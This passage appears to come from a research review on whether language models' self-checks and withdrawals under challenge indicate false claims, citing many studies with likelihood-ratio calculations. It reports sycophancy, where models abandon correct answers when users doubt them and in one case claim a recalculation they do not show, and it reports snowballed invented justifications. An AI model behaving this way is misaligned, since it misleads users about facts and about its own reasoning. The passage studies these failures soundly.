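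A different learner could settle on one guess for each unknown birthday and repeat it in every session. Its answers would be wrong about as often, but they would pass any test of consistency. Its δ would be large, though, because it would put nearly all its probability on dates that are right only 1 time in 365. Pretraining pushes towards a small δ, so it also pushes towards unstable errors. This follows from the definition of δ, although Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to explain how often models err, not how they respond to repeated questions.

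The argument is weaker for the chatbots people use, because training after pretraining changes the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained chatbot to have a large δ, since it should abstain where a pretrained model would guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that invented claims are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. But most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who select models by their scores favour those that guess.

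Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link between once-seen facts and false output. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records at a time. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on made-up biographies. For one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false output by roughly 40%, although the share of once-seen facts stayed the same. They explain that the repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it drew less often on facts it had barely learned. The study did not measure whether the remaining false statements varied from sample to sample.

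The singleton rate does not explain every kind of invention. Academic papers appear repeatedly on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because neural networks store such information less reliably than a database of titles would.

### Testing the idea on invented references

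Agrawal and colleagues ran an early direct test, also on references. They picked 200 computer-science topics at random and had six models produce five titles on each, for 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if nothing came up. To check these labels, four computer scientists went through 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the labels on all 100, and the other three each agreed on 99.

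GPT-4 had the lowest share of invented titles, at 46.8%, compared with 59.6% for ChatGPT, 73.6% for GPT-3, and between 66% and 77% for three sizes of Llama 2. Many of the invented titles looked like blends of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could combine a real title about access control in grid computing with another about access control in the cloud.

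The researchers scored each check by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title gets a better score than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, asking for the authors in three sessions reached 0.878, and the best direct question, which asked whether the reference exists, reached 0.887. Asking for the authors worked better than the direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Averaging the scores from both kinds of question worked best for every model.

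An AUROC does not correspond to a single likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. The table gives approximate ratios, assuming that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores do only approximately.

| AUROC | False claims that fail if 5% of true ones do | False claims that fail if 20% of true ones do |
|---|---|---|
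| 0.60 | 10% (ratio 2) | 31% (ratio 1.6) |
| 0.75 | 24% (ratio 5) | 54% (ratio 2.7) |
| 0.88 | 51% (ratio 10) | 79% (ratio 4) |

If one of GPT-4's titles failed a check with a ratio of 4, the probability that it was invented would rise from 47% to about 78%. That would help someone compiling a reading list, but about a fifth of the titles they discarded for failing the check would be real.

Agrawal and colleagues found the checks ineffective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models. A weak model may reproduce a real title but be unable to name its authors. Some invented titles also received the same authors every time.

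These results concern whether a title is grounded. For titles, this is nearly the same as being correct, because a paper that appears on the web almost always exists. Most other claims can be grounded but false, like the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The AUROC of 0.88 therefore measures how well questioning separates grounded claims from invented ones. It would probably be lower for separating true claims from false ones in a field where the training data contains many errors.

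### Results on newer models

Kalai and colleagues ran a consistency check on four leading models in February 2026. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Each model answered twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers were consistent. It gave its first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

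The paper reports the share of correct answers and that share minus the share of wrong answers, both with and without the check. Subtracting and dividing those figures gives the failure rates and likelihood ratios below.

| Model | Correct answers that failed | Wrong answers that failed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 68% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 68% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 27% | 68% | 2.6 |
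| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 33% | 4.1 |

Wrong answers failed the check much more often than correct ones in all four models, so a failed check was evidence against an answer. The ratios are approximate because the paper rounds its figures, and Claude's could be anywhere from about 3 to 6. The models ran at their default settings, with no attempt to make the conditions comparable, so the differences between them may not mean much.

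In three of the models, a second answer agreed with a wrong first answer about a third of the time. A model choosing evenly among three answers would produce that figure, but so would a model that always repeats the same error on some questions and almost never gives the same answer twice on others. Two samples per question are too few to distinguish these cases.

The ratios for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the same, but 19% of the GPT-5 answers that failed the check were correct, compared with 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. The percentage was higher for Gemini 3 Pro because more of its answers were correct in the first place.

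Most other recent tests use smaller models and report only the AUROC. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applied semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B.

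*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports only 0.691 for the same Llama model on TriviaQA, using a compressed version that runs on personal devices. But that version answered only about 12 of 200 questions (6%) correctly, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.499 to 0.859. A method that takes much less computation, because it compares the wording of the samples rather than their meaning, scored 0.836. With answers this short, the wording may carry most of the information.

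The type of question can matter more than the model. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.745 on TriviaQA but only 0.577 on biomedical questions and 0.454 on school arithmetic problems, all with one model. The simpler version, which counts answers and ignores their token probabilities, did better on all eight datasets, but its scores also varied, from 0.53 to 0.76. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for a new method that combines it with 30 other signals. The 0.595 may be too low, because researchers who propose a new method have little incentive to optimize an older one.

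Better ways of scoring the samples are unlikely to raise these figures much. Xue and colleagues estimated the upper limit by training a neural network to predict whether a model's answer was false, using only the agreement between the model's samples. The best existing methods came close to the network's score on both datasets and all three models tested. Those models were older (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B), but the result suggests that the limit comes from how much information the samples provide.

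### Invented support for an earlier answer

A model can also invent a claim that it can recognise as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the model writes. In their experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". A model has to produce that first word in a single step, but some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, take more steps. Once the word is in the context, the most probable continuation is an explanation that fits it. If the answer is wrong, the explanation has to be wrong too, which they call *snowballing*.

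"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" reports tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions, chosen so that a wrong answer would need a specific false statement to support it. One set was about whether a number is prime, and all the numbers were. Another was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The last was about whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities, and none of the lists did. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. The researchers then extracted the false supporting statement from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of these statements and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

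Asking the models to think step by step before answering prevented most wrong answers. Both models got every senator question right, and errors fell to 10% or less on questions about primes and 30% or less on questions about flights. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed statement about 95% of the time. Raising the temperature made little difference.

These claims fail a check in a new session for a different reason than the invented author lists do. The model may have had the information to answer correctly, and the new session removes the earlier answer that led to the mistake. Sampling again may be less effective if the mistake stays in the context.

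Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related pattern in longer answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. A claim without support on the web made the next claim more likely to lack support too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Unsupported claims that directly followed another had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of them. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore miss more of these later claims. Chakrabarti explains that the model's uncertainty rises when it starts the first invention and falls again within a token, because the text that follows is easy to predict from the text before it.

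The rejection rates of 67% and 87% are not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested only false statements, so they measured how often the models reject false claims but not how often they reject true ones. A model that answered "no" to every checking question would have scored 100%. The wording of the questions may also make "no" the more likely answer, since most numbers are not divisible by 13 and most senators did not attend any particular college. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected 10% of similar true statements, the ratio would be 8.7, but if it rejected half of them, the ratio would be 1.7.

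## Why true claims fail the same questions

A true claim can fail a self-check that asks for something the model never learned. Many texts cite a paper by its title and shorten the list of authors to "et al.", so a model can learn a real title without learning who wrote the paper. When someone asks for the authors, the model makes them up, and the lists differ between sessions just as they do for an invented title.

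This can greatly weaken a check. The earlier example with four made-up author lists, in which 94% of invented titles and 14% of real ones failed, assumed that the model had learned the author list for every real paper it named. Suppose it has learned the lists for only 60% and makes up lists for the rest. Real titles then fail 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 94% = 46% of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops from 6.6 to 2. In general, if the model lacks the detail for a share m of its true claims, the ratio cannot exceed 1/m. Here m is 0.4, so the limit is 2.5, however reliably the model gives the lists it has learned.

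Producing a fact, recognising it when stated and recalling related details are separate abilities. Most self-checks test a different ability from the one that produced the claim, so a true claim can fail because the model is worse at the ability being tested. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces a fact and how well it judges a stated one.

### How models learn and forget facts

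Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked this gap during training. Counting how often a real fact appears in a model's training data is hard, so they used 150 made-up facts, 25 in each of six fields such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

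After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model to name the cure and to judge both Hoibalbali and a wrong cure. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well just by agreeing.

All eight models developed recognition before production. For a while, a model could judge the cure well above chance but almost never name it. During that period, a true claim would tend to pass a yes/no question but fail an open one. More training usually closed the gap, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end of training. The training loss, which developers use to track progress, did not show where the gap was.

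Davidson and colleagues suggest that judging is easier because it needs only a choice between two answers, while producing a name means picking the right token from the whole vocabulary several times in a row. Guessing also gets half of all yes/no questions right and almost no open ones, so the raw gap overstates the difference in ability. They therefore define a verification score that subtracts the result of guessing:

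V′ = (1 − α) · A + α · R − max(α, 1 − α)

Here A is the share of true statements that the model accepts, R is the share of false statements that it rejects, and α is the probability that a statement is false. If 10% of statements are false, a model that accepts everything gets 90% right and has a V′ of 0.

The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the made-up facts. Their recognition of the facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the facts.

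A third experiment replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but accepted both the new and old answers when they had to judge them. None of the new sentences mentioned that the old answer was wrong. This difference between producing and judging answers can also make a true claim fail. If a model correctly states who held an office in 2015 and the checking question leaves out the year, the model may name the current holder, which appears to contradict the claim. The claim might still pass a yes/no question.

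GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed traces of the same effect on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The researchers asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. When the claim was false, the odds that the models rejected it were roughly 40% lower if the song had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

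The gap does not appear in every test. Davidson and colleagues note that Song and colleagues found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They suggest that the training data covered those facts well enough for production to catch up. Their own training sentences were short and explicit, and the models learned them after pretraining, so the timing could differ for facts in ordinary text.

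### GPT 5.4 on basketball scores

Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4, on its low reasoning setting, about NBA games from around 2013. It gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The scores it produced account for at most 50 of the 80 percentage points, so it must have accepted at least 60% of the true scores it failed to produce.

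If a user proposes a score and GPT 5.4 rejects it, the likelihood ratio in favor of the score being false is 0.88/0.20 = 4.4. The rejection lowers a 50% chance that the score is true to about 19%. Given the paper's margins of error, the ratio could be from about 3.2 to 6.6.

The paper illustrates these rates with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a score. Alice is right. If its verdicts on the two scores are independent, GPT 5.4 accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both about 10% and neither 17.6%. It rejects Alice's true score 20% of the time, and in most of those cases it also rejects Bob's. Someone who asked only about Alice's score would not learn this and would take the rejection as evidence against her.

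The ratio of 4.4 does not apply to scores that GPT 5.4 produces itself. The researchers made the false scores by changing true ones by 1 to 10 points. A model gave its own errors a fairly high probability when it produced them, so it may accept more of them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers in a new session, with no information about which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own.

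If the same factors applied to GPT 5.4 and basketball, the model would reject between 46% and 76% of its own false scores, and the ratio would fall to between 2.3 and 3.8. But it would probably also reject fewer than 20% of its own true scores, because the true scores it rejected were likely mostly ones it could not produce. That would raise the ratio, and we can't tell which effect is larger without testing the model on its own answers.

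The rates also vary between models. The table uses averages over three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024: values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers. The ratios are calculated from Davidson and colleagues' averages. A true statement counts as rejected whenever a model did not accept it.

| Model | True statements rejected | False statements rejected | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with more reasoning |
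|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18% | 64% | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 29% | 54% | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 51% | 29% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 83% | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 75% | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22% | 56% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model, rejected true statements more often than false ones. Taken at face value, a rejection was therefore weak evidence that the statement was true, but Davidson and colleagues describe the model's verdicts as no better than random.

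With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Mini accepted more true statements and more false ones. Davidson and colleagues count this as a stronger bias towards agreeing, but it also makes a rejection stronger evidence that a statement is false. GPT 5.4 Mini's rejection rate fell from 29% to 9% for true statements, but only from 54% to 43% for false ones.

### Facts that a bare question does not bring out

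Whether a model can recall a fact depends on the text before the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They then asked four questions without the text, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered each one correctly more than half the time.

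GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

Asking the checking question in a new session, as the factored version of Chain-of-Verification does, can therefore make a model fail to support a true claim. The new session removes earlier errors that could mislead the model, but it also removes the text that helped it produce the claim, much as the Wikipedia passage helps it supply the missing words. Calderon and colleagues did not test claims from a model's own long answers, so how often this happens is unknown.

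Recall of stored facts fails most often when the subject is obscure. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a family of models. Its training data is public, so they could pick out people and things that appear in it exactly once. On multiple-choice questions about these, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 54% of the time, compared with 87% for common subjects. Its answers were also less stable, with the most common answer making up 74% of its samples on average, compared with 93% for common subjects.

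True claims about obscure subjects will therefore tend to fail a check based on repeated sampling more often. Models also invent more claims about such subjects, so users have more reason to check them, but a failure may be weaker evidence that a claim is false.

### The reversal curse

A model may also recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. They called this the *reversal curse*. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig there. The model's claim about Oasis would then fail a check that starts from the club, even though the claim is true.

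Recent models still have the problem, but it is smaller. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% if the question reversed that order. Reasoning before answering cut this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Reversing multiple-choice questions made them no harder for any of the 13 models, and nine did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them.

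Some training methods reduce the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if the model also has to predict A during training. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries instead of as one fact. If so, a failure in one direction is weak evidence of how well the model learned the other.

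Some reversed questions are not fair tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid reverse of the original statement. Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago, but so were many other people, so a model that names somebody else when asked who was born in Chicago has not contradicted this.

### Questions with more than one right answer

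A true claim can fail an open question that has several right answers, even if the model makes no mistake. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which helium and oganesson are both correct. A perfect judge would accept both, but a model is unlikely to produce them equally often. If it answers helium six times out of ten and oganesson four times, the semantic entropy is about 0.67, the same as in the sotorasib example, where one of the two answers was wrong.

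*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) reports a similar case in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The model accepted that poodles are mammals but was fairly unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It would probably have given another answer to an open question, and a strict comparison would have counted that against a true claim.

### Correct answers that a model never produces

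In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has stored but does not produce. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

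They then scored the candidates in several ways. Some scores, such as P(True), used the model's output probabilities. Another came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that they trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. For each question, they calculated

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

A K of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The researchers say a model has *hidden knowledge* when the internal score gives a higher K than any score based on output probabilities. K was 40% higher on average with the probe, and the increase ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

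For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. That share fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". P(True) was 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

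Testing with an open question would almost always reject the true claim that Volvo Buses makes the B58, while P(True) would accept both that claim and the false one about BMW Group. The probe does better, but a user can't run it as a self-check because it needs access to the model's activations and a set of answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

A model that never gives an answer in 1,000 attempts at a question will rarely make that claim when asked the question again. Hidden knowledge therefore matters mainly when the claim comes up in another context, such as a longer text. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because the experiments take so much computation.

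### Models that reject their own correct answers

A model can also reject a true claim it has just made, even when no user has questioned the claim. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It answered 75.5% correctly, and it rejected 2% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones.

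The likelihood ratio is about 16, although rounding alone could put it anywhere from 13 to 21. A rejection was therefore strong evidence against an answer, mainly because Gemma rarely rejected correct ones. Still, about 16% of the answers it rejected were correct.

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. Their statistics imply that it rejected about 69% of the most plausible supplied answers and 32% of its own errors. This supports the warning about the basketball scores, since a test with supplied errors would have made Gemma look about twice as good at catching its own mistakes as it was.

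Gemma was also better at noticing its errors than at correcting them. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

Models reject more of their correct work when the task is harder. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of its own correct responses and about 15% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it.

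OLMo 2 7B may have rejected most of its correct answers. In the study by Ye and colleagues, it answered 76% of academic questions correctly but judged only 28% of its own answers correctly. Even if it misjudged every wrong answer, it must also have misjudged more than 60% of the correct ones. Ye and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, but a model that accepted all its answers would have judged 76% of them correctly. They do not report how the verdicts were split, and uninterpretable replies may have counted as errors, so the 60% figure is uncertain.

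Sometimes it is clear which of a model's two conflicting answers is right. Gemma 2 2B's most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but when Rodriguez and colleagues asked it whether olives are fruit, it answered no. Olives are botanically fruit, so the model had rejected its own correct completion.

In other studies, a mismatch between a model's output and its later judgement doesn't show which one was wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports how well ten models' judgements agreed with their own output, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when the model had to give a valid example of a concept, 0.60 when it had to list several, and 0.40 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct and then answer it. A mismatch on the last task could mean that the model rewrote the question badly or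 that it answered a good question wrongly.

Gemini 2.5 once described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all three attributes. The line is clearly marked, but people could disagree about the rest, so neither answer is plainly wrong. The study measured agreement between answers and had no outside record of which were correct. Some of the disagreement was also random. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched each test's most common result.

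### Computed answers

Davidson and colleagues treat facts that a model has to remember separately from answers it has to work out, because checking a solution can take far less work than finding it. For example, you can easily confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them. But the final answer to a competition problem is often just a number, and checking it can mean solving much of the problem again.

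Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every answer is a known whole number, so there is no doubt about which answers were right. GPT 5.4 Mini produced eight solutions to each problem and then had to pick one. At least one of the eight was correct for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a correct one for only 36 (41.9%). In the other 11, it chose a wrong solution even though it had also produced a correct one.

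Producing a correct answer in eight attempts is easier than picking it out, so the gap does not mean that the model's judgement was useless. GPT 5.4 Mini achieved 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43%. Picking the most common answer did not solve the problem either. When the correct answer is in the minority, most of the other samples contradict it, so it will fail a check based on repeated sampling.

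## What it shows when a model withdraws a claim under challenge

Unlike a neutral question, such as when a politician was born, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" implies that the model's earlier answer may be wrong. A model may therefore withdraw a claim because the user doubted it, whether or not the claim is true.

Training makes models more likely to withdraw claims under challenge. After pretraining, developers adjust chatbots partly using ratings of their answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both human raters and the models trained to predict their ratings can favour agreeable answers over correct ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) gives this preference as a source of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

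### Why a model gives up an answer

Some models change their answers even when nobody doubts them, so measuring the effect of doubt requires a comparison without it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay the same question and answer with and without a doubting line from the user, and ask for a final answer each time. The effect of the doubt is the difference in how often the model changes its answer.

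In one arithmetic task, a simple program changes two counters round by round, and the model has to work out whether one of them ends above or below a given number. Only two answers are possible, so a model that switches from a wrong answer always reaches the right one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged. Under four of the six polite wordings, it wrote out intermediate values in 70 to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without the doubting line. Of the replies with a calculation, 85 to 94% ended on the right answer. The wording "I don't think your answer is right" raised Sonnet's withdrawal rate by 65 percentage points more for wrong answers than for right ones.

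Claude Haiku 4.5 more often just switched sides. In one conversation, it had correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5 (the true value was 87), but the user was fairly confident of the opposite. Haiku announced a careful recalculation but showed none, and gave a value of 94. When the user expressed such an opinion and Haiku showed no calculation, it switched sides 98% of the time.

A withdrawal can also reflect uncertainty that was there before the challenge. Huang and Zhang asked models 21 times whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable, then had the user state the opposite view. This changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer in about 92% more of the replays for the ten questions on which its answers had been most divided, but in only 17.5% more for those on which all 21 had agreed. The study shows that a challenge has more effect on unstable answers. It doesn't show that those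 answers were wrong, because it treats none of the moral answers as correct. Unstable answers to factual questions are more often wrong, so if the same tendency holds there, withdrawal would be some evidence against a claim.

But uncertainty does not explain every withdrawal. When Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B's answers to multiple-choice questions in *Room to Reconsider*, the model abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability.

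### Withdrawing an answer and correcting it

The likelihood ratio for a withdrawal is the rate at which a model withdraws wrong answers divided by the rate at which it withdraws right ones. Many studies instead report how often a model corrects its wrong answers. This correction rate is only a minimum for the withdrawal rate of wrong answers, because a model can also replace a wrong answer with another wrong one or with no answer.

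The most discouraging result comes from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). When challenged on trivia questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. These rates alone don't establish that a withdrawal is evidence *for* a claim.

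The figures do not establish whether withdrawing an answer is evidence that it was wrong. Counting replies that dropped the answer without replacing it, Qwen withdrew 43.2% of its right answers and Llama withdrew 51.4%. Qwen withdrew at least 12.5% of its wrong answers and Llama at least 14.0%, and each possibly withdrew all of them. The likelihood ratio, which is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 for Qwen and from 0.3 to 1.9 for Llama. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that the two rates are not directly symmetric, since there are many wrong answers to switch to but only one right one.

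A challenge can even lower a model's accuracy while each withdrawal remains evidence against the claim. Lee gives the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a) · c − a · k

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that become right, and k is the share of right answers that become wrong. The challenge helps only if a is below c/(c + k). On a set of science questions, OLMo 2 7B started with 76.6% of its answers right, corrected 36.8% of the wrong ones and lost 12.8% of the right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, because it had far more right answers to lose (the fall is within the margin of error). But it was still at least 2.9 times as likely to withdraw a wrong answer as a right one.

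In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged ten models' answers on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17% on average. Yet all ten withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. The difference was large for GPT-4, which withdrew 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but small for Llama 2 13B, which withdrew 63.5% and 58.8%.

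### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly challenged Claude Haiku on difficult multiple-choice questions. The share of wrong first answers that the model changed rose to 50% by the fourth turn, while the share of right first answers that it changed stayed at about 10%. These results and the seemingly contradictory ones from Aamir and Bin Adil could both be true of the same model, because Liu and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another.

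The ratio of 5 applies only to the fourth turn, not to a whole conversation. If each follow-up changed 10% of the remaining right answers, seven follow-ups would change about 52% of them. Even if every wrong answer also changed, the ratio for the whole conversation could not exceed 1.9. A user who keeps doubting a claim until the model withdraws it therefore learns less from the withdrawal than a user who doubts it once.

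Other differences between the studies are real. Aamir and Bin Adil extended their work to eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) and found that larger models lose fewer right answers for each one they correct. The rate of switching from right to wrong, divided by the rate of switching from wrong to right, fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.7 in the largest (14 billion). In the Llama models it fell from 3.6 to 1.0. These results contradicted their prediction that challenges would do more harm than good at every size. The largest Qwen model corrected 22.9% of its wrong answers and switched away from 15.1% of its right ones, so it was at least 1.5 times as likely to switch to a new answer when its first answer was wrong as when it was right. This estimate is rough because each model received only 120 to 224 challenges to wrong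 answers.

The length of the reply also matters. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it lost 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, which raises the minimum likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 3.2. In their larger study, Aamir and Bin Adil asked for concise answers and cut replies off at 150 tokens, which may have hidden some corrections. More space probably helps less with trivia than with problems a model can work through, since a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

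A model's withdrawal of a claim can be evidence for or against the claim, depending on how the challenge is worded. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, "Are you sure?" increased Haiku 4.5's withdrawals of wrong answers by 17.5 points more than its withdrawals of right ones. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, the increase was 16.5 points larger for right answers. These figures are adjusted for how stable the answers were beforehand, so they do not convert directly into likelihood ratios.

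Some apparent differences between types of challenge come from the wording of a single sentence. Aamir and Bin Adil first found that an emotional appeal had a much larger effect on Llama-3.2-1B than simple doubt did, but the difference disappeared when they used five versions of each challenge. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the challenge to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B gave in 8 points less often on the same 36 questions.

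### Doubting an answer and suggesting another

Users often challenge an answer and suggest their own at the same time, as in "No, I think it was 1912." *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the challenge from the suggestion. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then continued the same conversations with different follow-up messages.

| Follow-up message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
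|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects, with no other answer | 71 | 12 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

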